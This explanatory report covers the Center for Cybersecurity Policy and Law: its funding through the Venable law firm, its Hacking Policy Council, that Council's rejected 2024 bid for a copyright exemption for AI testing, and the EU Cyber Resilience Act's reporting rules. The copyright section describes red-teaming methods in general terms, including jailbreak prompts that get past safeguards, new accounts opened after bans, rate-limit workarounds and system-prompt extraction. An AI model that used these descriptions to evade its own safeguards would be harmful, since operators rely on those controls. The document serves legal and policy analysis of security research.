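# The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law and its work on AI security

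## What is the Center, who pays for it and who runs it?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law ("the Center") is a nonprofit trade organisation in Washington that brings technology and security companies together to influence government policy on cybersecurity. The law firm Venable set it up in 2017, and Ari Schwartz, a former White House official, is the Center's executive director. The Center does most of its public work under the names of the groups it hosts, including two that readers of AI policy are likely to come across. The Cybersecurity Coalition ("the Coalition"), a group of cybersecurity and technology companies, advises US agencies on how to secure AI systems. The Hacking Policy Council ("the Council") represents companies that look for software flaws or receive reports of them, and it has campaigned for legal protection for outsiders who test AI systems.

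### From the White House to a law firm

Schwartz worked at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, before becoming senior director for cybersecurity on the National Security Council staff. There he coordinated policy on defending networks, including protecting critical infrastructure and promoting security standards. Venable (2015) announced on 7 October of that year that he was joining the firm as managing director of cybersecurity services. He would advise companies on managing risk, partly by helping them apply the Cybersecurity Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that writes widely used voluntary security guidance.

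Four months later, on 18 February 2016, Arbor Networks, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft, Oracle, Rapid7 and Symantec launched the Coalition, then under the name Coalition for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. According to the Coalition for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Leading Cybersecurity Technology Providers Launch Coalition To Address Critical Policy Issues* (2016), it also sent NIST comments on the Cybersecurity Framework. So the Coalition is older than the body that now hosts it. (The Center's own timeline enters the Coalition under December 2017, but the press release settles the earlier date.)

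The Center followed in 2017. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Our Story* describes it as independent and also places its founding "within Venable LLP's Cybersecurity Services group". The Center added one group on digital identity and another on hardware flaws in 2018, one for Latin American security professionals in 2022, and the Council on 13 April 2023. *Our Mission* states that another group, the Cyber Operations Policy Coalition, aims to develop rules for joint cyber defence by government and industry. The coalition's steering committee includes Microsoft, the telecoms company Lumen and non-corporate members such as a programme at American University.

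### A business league, not a charity

The Center is a 501(c)(6) organisation under US tax law, a class that includes business leagues, chambers of commerce and professional football leagues. The IRS, the federal tax agency, defines a business league as an association of people with a common business interest, whose activities must improve conditions for a whole line of business. A league may not exist to perform particular services for individuals, and none of its net earnings may benefit a private shareholder. It may lobby if the lobbying serves its tax-exempt purpose, but it may then have to tell members what part of their dues pays for lobbying or pay a tax on the spending.

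A charity under section 501(c)(3) must serve a public purpose and can lobby only to a limited extent. In return, its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, which donors to the Center cannot do. The Center called itself a "think tank" when it launched the Council (Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, 2023), and reporters repeated the phrase. The term has no legal meaning, but many of the best-known think tanks are charities. Readers who expect a research institute may not realize that the Center has the legal form of a trade association, and that trade associations properly argue for their industry.

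### The tax returns

The Center files a yearly return with the IRS on Form 990. *Center For Cybersecurity Policy And Law*, a page in ProPublica's database of these returns, lists revenue of $3,215,699 for 2023, up from $1,758,880 in 2019. Of the 2023 revenue, 99.7% was "program service revenue", which means payment for an organisation's own activities rather than gifts. For a business league, this is usually the fees companies pay to belong. The Center reported nothing on the separate line for membership dues, but that line is for dues that amount to donations.

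The balance sheet fits this reading. Intellispect, another site that republishes returns, shows $2,339,585 of deferred revenue at the end of 2023 (income for services the Center had not yet delivered) and $2,486,034 in bills that others had not yet paid. An organisation that invoices its members in advance would have similar figures. This is still an inference, because the figures on these sites don't show who paid or which companies contribute most.

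In 2023 the Center paid its officers and directors nothing and spent $7,840 on all other salaries. Its largest expense was $2,719,463 in management fees, three quarters of its total spending of $3,613,792. Civic Intelligence's *Venable LLP*, which collects the payments that nonprofits have reported making to the firm, shows that the Center reported paying Venable $2,725,095 for management that year. The two sums differ by only $5,632, so the management fees almost certainly went to Venable.

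| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Paid to Venable | Venable's share of expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2,173,500 | $2,099,730 | $1,758,912 | 84% |
| 2021 | $2,321,047 | $2,309,520 | $1,903,858 | 82% |
| 2022 | $3,057,764 | $2,243,008 | $1,817,298 | 81% |
| 2023 | $3,215,699 | $3,613,792 | $2,725,095 | 75% |

Over the four years, Venable received about $8.2 million from the Center, or 80% of the Center's spending. That is the largest sum from any of the 22 nonprofits on Civic Intelligence's list. The payment rose by half in 2023, the year the Council started, and the Center ran a deficit of $398,093. The published figures do not divide spending among the Center's groups, so they don't show whether the Council contributed to the higher payment or the deficit.

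Smaller expenses in 2023 included $220,000 in legal fees, $91,126 for travel and $28,825 for lobbying. The lobbying figure covers only fees to outside lobbyists, so it is a poor measure of the Center's efforts to persuade officials. As of mid-2026, neither ProPublica nor Civic Intelligence listed a 2024 return for the Center, although Civic Intelligence had 2024 returns from two other Venable clients.

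### Who does the work, and who is in charge

The Center has a wage bill of $7,840 and, in effect, no staff of its own. Venable's people run it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Board Members* page lists Schwartz as executive director of the Center and a managing director at Venable, and his deputy, Bri Law, as a senior project manager at the firm. Harley Geiger, who coordinated the Council at its launch, was a Venable attorney, and the press contact for the launch was his Venable email address. Venable's *Cybersecurity Services*, a page for prospective clients, has listed the Coalition among the firm's policy services as "a single voice in influencing government policy".

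A board of six unpaid directors has formal authority over the Center. Each works one hour a week, according to the 2023 tax return. David Hoffman, the chairman, teaches at Duke University and used to be a senior lawyer at Intel. Lorrie Cranor directs the security and privacy institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Jen Ellis founded the consultancy NextJenSecurity, and Alexander Niejelow runs a cybersecurity advisory firm. The other two work for Coalition members. Eric Wenger is at Cisco, one of the Coalition's founders, and Sam Curry is at Zscaler, which joined in August 2024 (Cybersecurity Coalition, 2024).

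None of this is improper on its face. Small trade associations often hire an outside firm to manage them, and the ban on private benefit does not stop a business league from paying a fair price for services. But the Center's executive director holds a senior post at the contractor that receives most of its money, and directors who work an hour a week have limited means of supervising him. The published figures don't show how the board sets Venable's fee, whether the firm profits from it, or who decides what the Center argues for. The Center's own account, which may well be right, is that its positions are the consensus of its member companies. In that case Venable would be more an administrator for the members than the source of the Center's positions.

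### The Hacking Policy Council

A vulnerability is a weakness in software or hardware that an attacker can use. Outsiders find many of them, and the usual practice is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and the details become public only after the maker has fixed the flaw. Some organisations publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains how outsiders may look for flaws and report them. Some also pay for reports through a bug bounty.

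The arrangement depends on the maker's goodwill. Axios' *Legal and lobbying aid arrives for cybersecurity researchers* (2023) explained that some companies play down the flaw and others threaten to sue the finder under anti-hacking or copyright law. A safe harbor shields people from legal liability if they meet stated conditions. Legislators can write one into law, or a company can promise one to people who test its products.

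Bugcrowd, Google, HackerOne, Intel, Intigriti and Luta Security founded the Council in April 2023 with four goals:

- a more favourable legal environment for vulnerability disclosure, bug bounties, security research, penetration testing (authorised simulated attacks) and "independent repair for security";
- closer collaboration among security experts, businesses and policymakers;
- no new legal restrictions on research, testing or disclosure;
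- wider adoption of vulnerability disclosure policies.

In SC Media's *Industry launches hacking policy council, legal defense fund to support security research*, Charley Snyder, Google's head of security policy, described the Hacking Policy Council's founding membership as "a coalition of the willing" with no real criteria for joining. Members had already begun lobbying in Brussels over the draft Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products.

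Eric Goldstein, then a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US civilian networks, spoke in support at the launch. In remarks reported in The Record's *Cybersecurity firms to launch legal support fund, advocacy group for ethical hackers*, he argued that either a well-meaning person or a malicious one will find any given flaw, and that fear of the law deters only the well-meaning one. He added that the Justice Department had told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against unauthorised access to computers. That policy does not bind state prosecutors, foreign governments or companies that might sue.

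On the same day, the Center also announced the Security Research Legal Defense Fund ("the Fund") for people in that position. Google provided the initial money but did not disclose the amount. The Fund helps pay for a researcher's lawyer but does not represent anyone itself. Applicants must show financial need and good faith, and the board votes on each grant. James Dempsey, one of the first directors, gave two examples of the cases he had in mind. In 2008, Boston's transit authority sued three MIT students who had found security flaws in its fare system, and a judge barred them from presenting their work. In 2021, Missouri's governor threatened a newspaper after a reporter found teachers' Social Security numbers exposed on a state website.

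Accounts differed on who would run the Fund. The Record named the Center as the operator, as did Jeffrey Schwartz (2023), a journalist and not the Center's director, in *New Policy Group Wants to Improve Cybersecurity Disclosure, Support Researchers*. The Center's launch release called the Fund a standalone charity with its own board. The Fund is now a 501(c)(3), and Lucido Data's *Security Research Legal Defense Fund* puts its 2024 revenue at about $337,000. The Fund and the Center still share people. Geiger co-founded the Fund, and *Joining the Security Research Legal Defense Fund Board* (Ellis, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Jen Ellis, who is on the Center's board, became treasurer and Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd and a Council adviser, became a director.

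The Hacking Policy Council's advisory committee has also changed. Its original five members were Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, Amit Elazari of Intel, Casey Ellis, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security and Snyder. A later list on the Council's website had seven advisers. Cohen, Ellis and Snyder remained, Elazari and Moussouris had left, and Brian Gorenc, Katie Noble, Rob Spiger and Marilyn Vandermarliere had joined. Gorenc's employer, the security company Trend Micro, had joined the Council in September 2023.

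### How AI entered the goals

The Hacking Policy Council's launch documents contain no goal about AI. Today "AI red teaming" appears in two of its four goals. In the first, it replaced "independent repair for security", though the Council's general description of itself still includes independent repair. The change came after February 2024. In comments to NIST that month, the Council did not use the phrase "AI red teaming" to introduce itself, though it mentioned that many members were deeply involved in testing and red teaming AI.

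AI red teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. In ordinary security work, a red team imitates an attacker breaking into an organisation. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI extended the term to cover discriminatory outputs and other unwanted behaviour. Geiger and his colleague Tanvi Chopra noted this difference in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*.

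Geiger and Chopra distinguished between two kinds of flaw in AI systems. A security flaw lets an attacker do something like steal data or take control of the system. A trustworthiness flaw makes the system give biased, false or harmful answers, and can cause harm even without an attacker. Someone who coaxes a chatbot into giving discriminatory advice has found a fault worth fixing, but they doubted that existing legal protections for security research would cover that person. They asked agencies to clarify the law and extend the protections where they fell short.

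Academics, as well as companies that sell testing, were worried about this gap. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* cited a March 2024 open letter in which more than 350 signatories pointed out that research on AI safety and trustworthiness had no protection comparable to that for research on traditional software.

### What the members stand to gain

However, some of the Council's members do sell testing, including HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Intigriti, which run bug bounty platforms. The Council asks governments to make bug bounties legally safer and organisations to adopt more disclosure policies, and these changes can bring such companies business. In September 2020 CISA ordered federal agencies to publish disclosure policies within 180 days, and then worked with Bugcrowd on a shared site for bug reports, according to ITPro's *CISA launches security bug reporting program*.

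AI extends the market for security testing. HackerOne's *Unlocking Trust in AI* advertises the company's AI red teaming service and tells customers that such testing "is becoming a regulatory and business imperative". An analyst said in MSSP Alert's *HackerOne addresses the thorny issue of security testing AI systems* that a safe harbor framework HackerOne had drawn up for AI testing would lower the legal risk for security firms and so give them room to sell more of it.

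Google and Intel have a different stake because other people find flaws in their products. Google joined because of a wave of new laws that require companies to disclose vulnerabilities privately to governments, according to its *New initiatives to reduce the risk of vulnerabilities and protect researchers*.

The members argue that their interests match the public's. In TechTarget's *Hacking Policy Council launches, aims to improve bug disclosure*, Cohen said that old laws deter honest researchers because nobody can be sure what the laws forbid. Dave Gerry, Bugcrowd's chief executive, argued that most organisations lack the skilled staff to find their own flaws and can get that help from the hacker community. Curtis Franklin, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, agreed that modern systems are too complex for any one company to find every vulnerability.

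This is a good argument, and Goldstein, who had no bounty platform to sell, made much of it himself. The Center's Geiger and Chopra also warned, in their post on the executive order, against emphasising red teaming at the expense of other safeguards, so the Center's people have not simply promoted the product. But the argument is stronger for protecting researchers than for bug bounties in particular, because under a good law a researcher can report a flaw safely without a platform in between.

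The platforms' customers and the researchers also disagree over whether researchers should be free to publish the flaws they find. HackerOne and Bugcrowd let clients run private bounties under nondisclosure terms, so a researcher who accepts the money may never be able to publish the flaw. Tim Willis, who led Google's vulnerability-hunting team, complained at the launch that some companies use bounties to buy "a prolonged silence". That same week OpenAI opened a bounty programme that barred researchers from publishing what they reported, and Moussouris called the rule "shortsighted". Cohen answered that HackerOne advises clients to be as open as possible, but that some industries are not yet comfortable with openness.

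Cohen had presented the Council as the advocacy group that hackers lacked. Its founding members were all companies. When Axios raised the difficulty of representing such a large and varied community, Geiger said the Council would rely on community engagement to make well-intentioned hackers feel represented.

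## Did the Council win legal protection for people who test AI systems?

The Council asked for an exemption from federal copyright law for people who test AI systems. The government refused in October 2024 because the US Copyright Office concluded that the law probably does not forbid the usual ways of testing a chatbot, so testers did not need an exemption to use them.

### Protection for security research only

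People who test other companies' software worry about two federal laws. One is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, though a 2022 Justice Department policy gives good-faith security researchers some protection from it. The other is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. It has a temporary, renewable exemption for good-faith security research.

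Neither protection clearly covers people who test AI for trustworthiness flaws, such as discrimination, false answers, fake sexual images of real people and copied artwork. The Council published a paper about this gap on 12 December 2023, and Geiger and Chopra returned to it the following year in a post for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. Companies' vulnerability disclosure policies generally leave out these flaws too.

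The Council went after Section 1201 first. That law has a regular procedure for requesting exemptions, which the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lacks.

### How the exemptions work

Congress passed Section 1201 in 1998 to help copyright owners fight digital piracy. Its ban on breaking digital locks could also stop lawful uses, so Congress let the Librarian of Congress grant exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The first round, in 2000, produced two exemptions. In 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024).

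Each exemption lasts three years. Anyone who wants a new one must show that people want to use a type of copyrighted work without infringing copyright, and that Section 1201 is stopping them or probably will within the next three years. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) restated in its final rule that this must be shown by a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning it is more likely than not. The Register cannot recommend an exemption simply because the activity is good for society.

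### What the Council asked for

The request began in 2023, when Jonathan Weiss petitioned for permission to get past the locks on generative AI models to study their biases. The Copyright Office labelled it Class 4. Weiss filed no evidence in the first round of comments and did not attend the hearing. In December 2023, the Council, HackerOne and OpenPolicy, a firm led by former Council adviser Amit Elazari, took over arguing for the request and greatly expanded it. The Council wanted it to cover every kind of AI system and every kind of harmful output. The Council first used the term "alignment" research in its draft, but in its reply of 19 March 2024 it changed "alignment" to "trustworthiness", which NIST and international standards bodies already used. A group of academic researchers backed the new wording.

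The full draft appears in the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a letter of 20 August. The draft would have protected good-faith testing for "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs". The Council copied its safeguards from the security exemption. For example, the draft required researchers to work in a setting designed to avoid harm and barred them from using the results to help anyone infringe copyright. It also warned that, even with the new exemption, researchers might still be liable under other laws, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

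The Council listed three kinds of lock that testers face: account requirements, limits on how quickly a user can send requests, and safeguards against harmful answers. Geiger gave an example at the hearing on 17 April 2024, recorded in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024). A researcher tests an AI system for discrimination, and the company notices and suspends the account. The researcher then opens another account with a new email address and payment card and continues testing. Geiger considered this circumvention and thought the researcher needed an exemption.

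### The case against it

Most of the opponents came from the entertainment business. The lawyer Steven Englund represented film studios, record companies, video game makers and news publishers, and two other bodies represented the technology that protects DVDs and Blu-ray discs. ACT | The App Association, a trade group for software developers, also objected.

Englund thought the draft was far too broad. He argued that AI is in streaming services, video games and fraud detection, so a right to test "AI" could become a right to break the locks on films and games. Geiger answered that his proposal was narrower than the existing security exemption, which already applied to computer programs in general. Michael Ayers, for the Blu-ray group, then gave the example of a disc player that uses AI to sharpen the picture, and asked if someone could break into it to check whether it treated faces of different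 races equally. Geiger called this "a terrific example" of the research he wanted to protect, which confirmed that the opponents had read the draft correctly.

They also doubted that testers were breaking any locks. David Taylor, for the DVD group, said that the only way he knew to circumvent a password was to guess it by brute force, and that nobody was proposing to do so. Geiger replied that the statute also covers "avoiding" or "bypassing" a lock. An official from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Register must consult on exemptions, asked about jailbreak prompts, requests worded to get past a model's safeguards. Taylor did not think such prompts violated Section 1201 and compared them to cheats in a video game. Geiger argued that they did violate it if they revealed copyrighted material that a safeguard was protecting.

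The researchers' advocate had to argue that researchers were probably breaking the law, since otherwise they needed no exemption, while lawyers for copyright owners argued that they were not. Geiger saw a way to benefit from either answer. He told the U.S. Copyright Office that if jailbreak prompts were lawful, it would be "an excellent thing" to clarify that in writing. The Council and the academics repeated the request in their August letter.

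The most damaging objection was that something other than Section 1201 was deterring researchers. The Council relied heavily on the open letter of March 2024 that called for protection for AI research. Englund had searched it for any mention of Section 1201 or circumvention and found none. He found complaints about terms of service, the contracts that users accept when they open an account, and the Copyright Office cannot release anyone from a contract. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT who spoke for the academics, replied that the letter mentioned fear of legal reprisal and left out particular statutes because it was written for a wide community. He said his lab had considered testing one company's systems and had emailed the company but received no answer. But the lab was worried about liability for breaking the company's terms, so his example also supported Englund's objection.

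Morgan Reed of the App Association agreed that testing for bias was "pretty critical" but thought the Copyright Office was the wrong place to settle the matter. He pointed out that people from Google and Microsoft sat on the Council's own advisory committee, and suggested that researchers email them. A company can indeed authorise tests of its own systems without the government's help, but Google's permission doesn't cover another company's model. Geiger and Longpre added that thousands of researchers could not negotiate with every AI company, and that those who negotiated might lose some independence.

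### Support from inside the government

The Council found more support among officials. Two days before the hearing, the Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to the Copyright Office in support of an exemption for good-faith research on harmful outputs. It conceded that the existing security exemption might not be "sufficiently broad" to cover work outside security. Its support was valuable because the department prosecutes people under anti-hacking law. Englund suggested that the section's lawyers had been thinking mainly of security, but the passages that the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers quoted from the letter explicitly mention bias.

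In May 2024, Senator Mark Warner wrote asking the Office to consider expanding the security exemption to cover "safety" flaws, including bias. He also asked for clear ways to recognise good faith.

NTIA supported the exemption in September, although it agreed with the Copyright Office that nearly all the testing methods in the filings fell outside Section 1201. Its one exception was a jailbreak prompt that makes a model reveal its system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions to the model. In response to Englund's point about contracts, NTIA said that breaking a contract may carry a lower penalty than violating Section 1201, so a researcher willing to risk the first might still be deterred by the second.

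### What the Copyright Office decided

On 18 October 2024, Shira Perlmutter, the Register, recommended that the Librarian refuse the exemption, and the final rule took effect ten days later. She emphasised that the research was valuable and that she was not ruling on its merits.

Perlmutter first narrowed the request to generative AI that companies run on their own servers, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, because nearly all the evidence concerned it. The Council's side had not named anyone whose research on a device or a downloaded model had suffered. The academics had themselves written in one paper that outside testers favoured Meta's downloadable models because they could run them without risking an account.

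The Council's draft covered work on a "lawfully acquired device" or on someone else's computer system with the owner's authorisation, so it would not protect a person who tests a company's chatbot against its wishes. Perlmutter noted that a person who has the company's permission does not need an exemption. NTIA had proposed dropping the authorisation condition, but Perlmutter had "significant reservations" because this would let people break digital locks on servers they had no legal right to use, while the companies paid for the computing.

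Perlmutter found that the research probably did not infringe copyright, and that all four fair use factors would favour it. The Council lost because it could not show that Section 1201 was holding the research back. One study included only a small experiment on Baidu's chatbot Ernie because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspensions. Midjourney banned Reid Southen after he reported that its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures, but he opened more accounts and finished the project. Perlmutter accepted that bans had hampered such work, but she saw no sign that Section 1201 had, or that Midjourney had threatened Southen with it. Tim Boucher, a trust and safety researcher whom another service had banned, gave the Council a statement of support, but a ban alone does not show that Section 1201 is the problem.

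Perlmutter wanted at least one concrete example of research that someone had abandoned because of Section 1201, though she did not insist on lawsuits or threatening letters as proof. The U.S. Copyright Office found no such example in the filings. This is a hard standard to meet, because people rarely document the projects they never start. Still, the academics' own work supported her. In a March 2024 paper proposing that AI companies promise good-faith testers a safe harbor, Longpre and his co-authors admitted that legal protection alone would not prevent account suspensions.

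Perlmutter then considered each kind of lock:

- **Accounts.** A login system is a real lock, but someone who opens a new account after a ban and signs in with valid details has not broken it. Most of the district courts that have considered the use of valid credentials agree.
- **Limits on requests.** These require users to hold back. The statute is about locks that require users to supply something, such as a password, before they get access. She concluded that the workarounds described in the filings were probably not circumvention.
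- **Safeguards.** A nearly endless variety of prompts gets through them, and the system seems to process a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other. Retraining a model so that its safeguards weaken would probably not count as breaking a lock either.

Another reason she gave for refusing was that an exemption might suggest that anyone outside its terms was breaking the law, when they probably were not.

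NTIA had also suggested reading the existing security exemption to include some research on bias. Perlmutter declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand it. The Council had asked for a new exemption instead, though Warner and the Justice Department had pointed to the existing one. Petitioning to expand the existing exemption may not have helped much, because it also requires a lawfully acquired device or the owner's permission.

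### One researcher, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a company's chatbot discriminates when it advises people looking for a flat. She sends it pairs of questions that are identical except for the applicant's name. The table shows her legal position if she goes further, assuming the company forbids such testing.

| Step | Section 1201 | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks ordinary questions through her own account | No lock to break | Breach of the company's terms |
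| Uses prompts that get past the safeguards | Probably lawful | Breach of terms, suspension |
| Works around a limit on requests | Probably lawful | Breach of terms, suspension |
| Opens a new account after a ban | Probably lawful | Breach of terms, possibly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
| Breaks into the login system | Possible violation | The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and other laws |
| Breaks the encryption on a device to study the AI inside | Probable violation if her purpose is not security | Depends on the device and its licence |

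The fourth step probably carries the most legal risk of those an ordinary researcher would take. The company's ban makes clear that she no longer has permission, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act concerns access without permission. Perlmutter offered no view on that law, and she said she was not approving of people who open new accounts to get around a ban.

An exemption would have made the most difference at the last step. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy acknowledges that Section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security. Ayers's disc player was an example of this, but it was a hypothetical raised by an opponent. The Council had no real researcher who faced this problem.

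### Was it a partial victory?

IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported the outcome as a defeat. The Council's side was more positive. Geiger and Chopra wrote that AI testers had "cause to celebrate" because the Copyright Office had taken up the Council's request to clarify the law. HackerOne's title, *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, was similarly positive, although the company admitted that the ruling gave less protection than it had wanted.

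"Partial victory" is a fair description of the legal position. If a company threatens a tester under Section 1201 for using jailbreak prompts, the tester's lawyer can now cite the Copyright Office, which advises the government on that law. But courts can disagree with the Office, and Perlmutter repeatedly limited her conclusions to the evidence in front of her. Geiger and Chopra were also careful, writing only that researchers "may not be liable".

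Saying that the Council won legal protection overstates what its advocacy achieved. The clarification was the Council's second choice, and the Office reached it by rejecting the Council's main argument and largely accepting its opponents' argument. The Council was also not solely responsible for the clarification, since NTIA had asked the Office to comment on which methods the law covers. The practical gain is even smaller, because nobody had shown that a company had used Section 1201 against an AI tester, and the dangers that researchers did describe, such as bans and breach-of-contract claims, remain.

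### Since the ruling

After the ruling, Geiger and Chopra reported that the Justice Department was exploring protection under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for people who disclose flaws in AI systems. They urged researchers to work with the department and with legislators.

HackerOne tried a contractual approach instead, publishing a voluntary safe harbor framework for good-faith AI research in January 2026. The framework is aimed at the obstacle Perlmutter had identified, the companies' own terms, but it can help only people who test the systems of companies that adopt it. Elazari, who co-founded a project that supplies companies with standard safe harbor wording for security research, had testified at the 2024 hearing that adoption of that wording was still not broad, even with CISA's support.

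The next round of Section 1201 exemptions has begun. Perlmutter had invited AI researchers to try again if they had evidence that the law was hindering them, and petitions were due on 24 August 2026. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes on 28 October. It plans to renew every existing exemption for which it received a petition, except the one for repairing medical devices, which it will reconsider. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists a petition for the good-faith security research exemption, so security testers should keep their protection until October 2030.

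It is unclear whether any of the ten classes concerns AI research. The Office's overview of the proceeding names only one, on software repair. The Council's public list of its work shows no filing in this round, but the list is incomplete. Supporters of the proposed classes have until 7 December 2026 to submit their first evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027. If nobody petitioned for an AI research exemption by the August deadline, the next regular opportunity will come in 2029.

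## What does the Council want done when a software flaw is found?

The Council wants flaws reported first to the people who can fix them, usually the product's maker. It opposes laws that require companies to tell governments about a flaw before a fix exists. The Council has argued this mainly in Brussels, where it lost on the central point. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it, even if there is no fix yet. The Council's side had more success on which flaws must be reported and how much the first report must contain.

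### The case against telling governments early

The Hacking Policy Council filed recommendations on the draft Act on 31 March 2023, two weeks before its own public launch, and issued a position statement on disclosure to governments on 14 June. The Center published an open letter, dated 3 October 2023, that gives the reasoning. More than 50 cybersecurity experts signed it, according to *Advocacy and Activism*, a list from disclose.io, a project whose members helped launch the Council.

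The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023) warned that dozens of government agencies would end up with a live list of unfixed flaws that they could not use to protect anyone. Attackers would want to steal the list. Even a report without full technical detail could help them, because a skilled person who knows that a flaw exists can work out the rest. Governments might also use the flaws for spying, and almost no EU country had transparent oversight to prevent this.

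The signatories also worried that if every report from an outsider set off many official notifications, companies might become less willing to receive such reports and researchers less willing to send them. They didn't think the duty would get flaws fixed sooner, since another part of the draft already required makers to fix them without delay. They wanted the EU to drop the duty, or to require makers to report only flaws that have a fix, within 72 hours of the fix becoming public.

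Groups with no product to sell had similar concerns. ISPAB, a US federal advisory board on information security, still thought early disclosure would increase risk after hearing from a European Commission official in October 2023. EFF, the digital rights group, pointed out that hackers have already broken into US intelligence systems that held information about unpatched flaws.

The Council applied the same principle in May 2023, when it asked the U.S. Treasury office that enforces sanctions to confirm that companies may accept vulnerability reports from people in sanctioned countries. A software maker that cannot accept a report may never learn about the flaw.

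### What the Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers practically all information technology products, both hardware and software (Ruohonen and Timmers, *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act*, 2024). It entered into force on 10 December 2024 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027, but reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and extend to products already on the market (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

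Manufacturers must report any "actively exploited vulnerability". Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*, an unofficial copy of the law, gives the definition: there must be reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without the owner's permission. A flaw that a researcher finds and reports privately does not meet that test unless an attacker has used it as well. (Makers must also report severe security incidents, on a slightly different timetable.)

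Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* sets out three steps for an exploited flaw:

- **Within 24 hours,** the maker sends an early warning. It only has to indicate that there is a reportable event and list the EU countries where the product is available.
- **Within 72 hours,** the maker sends a fuller notification that describes the event and any fix or workaround, taken or planned.
- **Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available,** the maker sends a final report.

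The maker files each report once, on a shared online platform. The report goes to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to the computer security incident response team of the country where the maker has its main establishment. That team normally passes it to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is sold. The maker must also inform affected users, but it need not tell the public.

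The first two deadlines run from when the maker becomes "aware" of the exploitation. The Commission considers a maker aware once an initial assessment has established the exploitation with a reasonable degree of certainty. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law, the platform does not yet record when the maker became aware of an exploited flaw, so a company needs its own records to prove it reported on time.

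Suppose an Irish company sells a home router in Ireland, France and Germany.

| Date in 2026 | What happens | What the company owes |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 5 October, 09:00 | A customer reports strange traffic from a router | Nothing yet |
| Tuesday 6 October, 15:00 | Engineers are reasonably certain that an attacker has used a flaw in it | The clock starts |
| Wednesday 7 October, 15:00 | Engineers are still looking for the cause | Early warning due |
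| Friday 9 October, 15:00 | Engineers are working on a fix | Fuller notification due |
| Tuesday 20 October | The company releases a security update | The 14 days start |
| Tuesday 3 November | Customers are installing the update | Final report due |

The Irish authorities and ENISA know about the flaw for 13 days before customers can get the update. Under the rule the letter's signatories wanted, the company would have had until 23 October to report anything.

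### Why the EU wants early reports

The European Commission gave its reasons in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... supplementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025), a follow-up rule on how national teams share reports. Reports give each team an overview of the threats in its own country and let it take protective measures, which raises security across the EU. EFF opposed the duty but recognised that it also aimed to protect the public from companies that leave flaws unpatched and their customers open to attack.

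These reasons are fairly strong for flaws that attackers are already using. At least one attacker knows about the router's flaw on 6 October, so secrecy protects the router's owners less than if only a researcher knew. A national team might tell important users to disconnect the router until the update arrives. A company also has reasons unrelated to security for keeping quiet, such as embarrassment, and several of the Council's members make products that fall under the Act.

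The signatories could reply that it is better for one attacker to exploit a flaw than for many to do so, and that a leak from a government database would give many attackers the chance. But the early warning now contains too little to be of much use to a thief. It is also of limited use to a national team, which may have to wait for the 72-hour notification before it can do much. The dispute is therefore mostly about that notification and who receives it.

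### What the Council's side got

Harley Geiger and Alex Botting wrote in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Vulnerability Management Under the Cyber Resilience Act*, shortly before the Act passed, that the Center had helped bring about three improvements to the Act's final wording. The reporting duty leaves out flaws that good-faith researchers identify, the 24-hour report needs less detail, and national teams have more freedom to delay passing reports on.

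The Commission's original text supports the claim about detail. *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022) would have required "details concerning that vulnerability" within the first 24 hours. The power to delay is less clearly the Center's achievement, because the same proposal, written before the Council existed publicly, already let ENISA hold back a report on "justified cybersecurity risk-related grounds". ISPAB, EFF and dozens of independent experts raised similar objections, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to the Center.

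The main request failed, since makers must still report flaws before they have a fix. The request to ban governments from using reported flaws for intelligence, surveillance or attack also failed. Geiger and Botting acknowledged that this concern remained, and said the Center would take it up with individual EU countries. Since October 2024, the Council has also commented on the Pall Mall Process, international talks on the spread and irresponsible use of commercial hacking tools. Its most recent comments were on 25 September 2026.

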